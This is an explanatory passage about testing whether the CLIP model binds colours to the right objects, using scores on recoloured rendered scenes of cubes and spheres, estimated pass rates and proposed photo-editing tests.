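The scores provide most of the evidence for binding. If 49 of 50 layouts passed, the true rate for scenes of this kind would probably be at least 89%, even if the two methods produced different maps. Agreement between the maps would add evidence that the preference comes from the cube and the sphere rather than another part of the picture.

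The result for "red sphere" should fit the same conclusion. If CLIP binds the words, "red sphere" should score clearly lower on the original picture than on the recoloured one, which does contain a red sphere. If CLIP only adds up the words, the two scores should be about equal, and both should be higher than the scores for "yellow cone". The test needs the scores because the map can look the same in both cases.

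The original CLIP would probably fail the test, since it performed close to chance on similar scenes in experiments by Koishigarina and colleagues. Their probes showed that such a failure is evidence against binding in the score, but not against binding in the image encoder.

If 25 of 50 layouts passed, the true rate would probably be between 36% and 64%. That is far above the 6% expected from coin tosses, so the score would reflect some information about the combinations, but not reliably. The next step would be to check whether the failures were concentrated in certain layouts, such as those with small objects.

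Even a perfect result would apply only to rendered cubes and spheres. Photographs of a brown dog beside a black cat and of a black dog beside a brown cat would be a harder test because they would differ in many ways besides colour. Swapping the colours by editing a single photograph could avoid those other differences, as long as the edited animals still looked natural.
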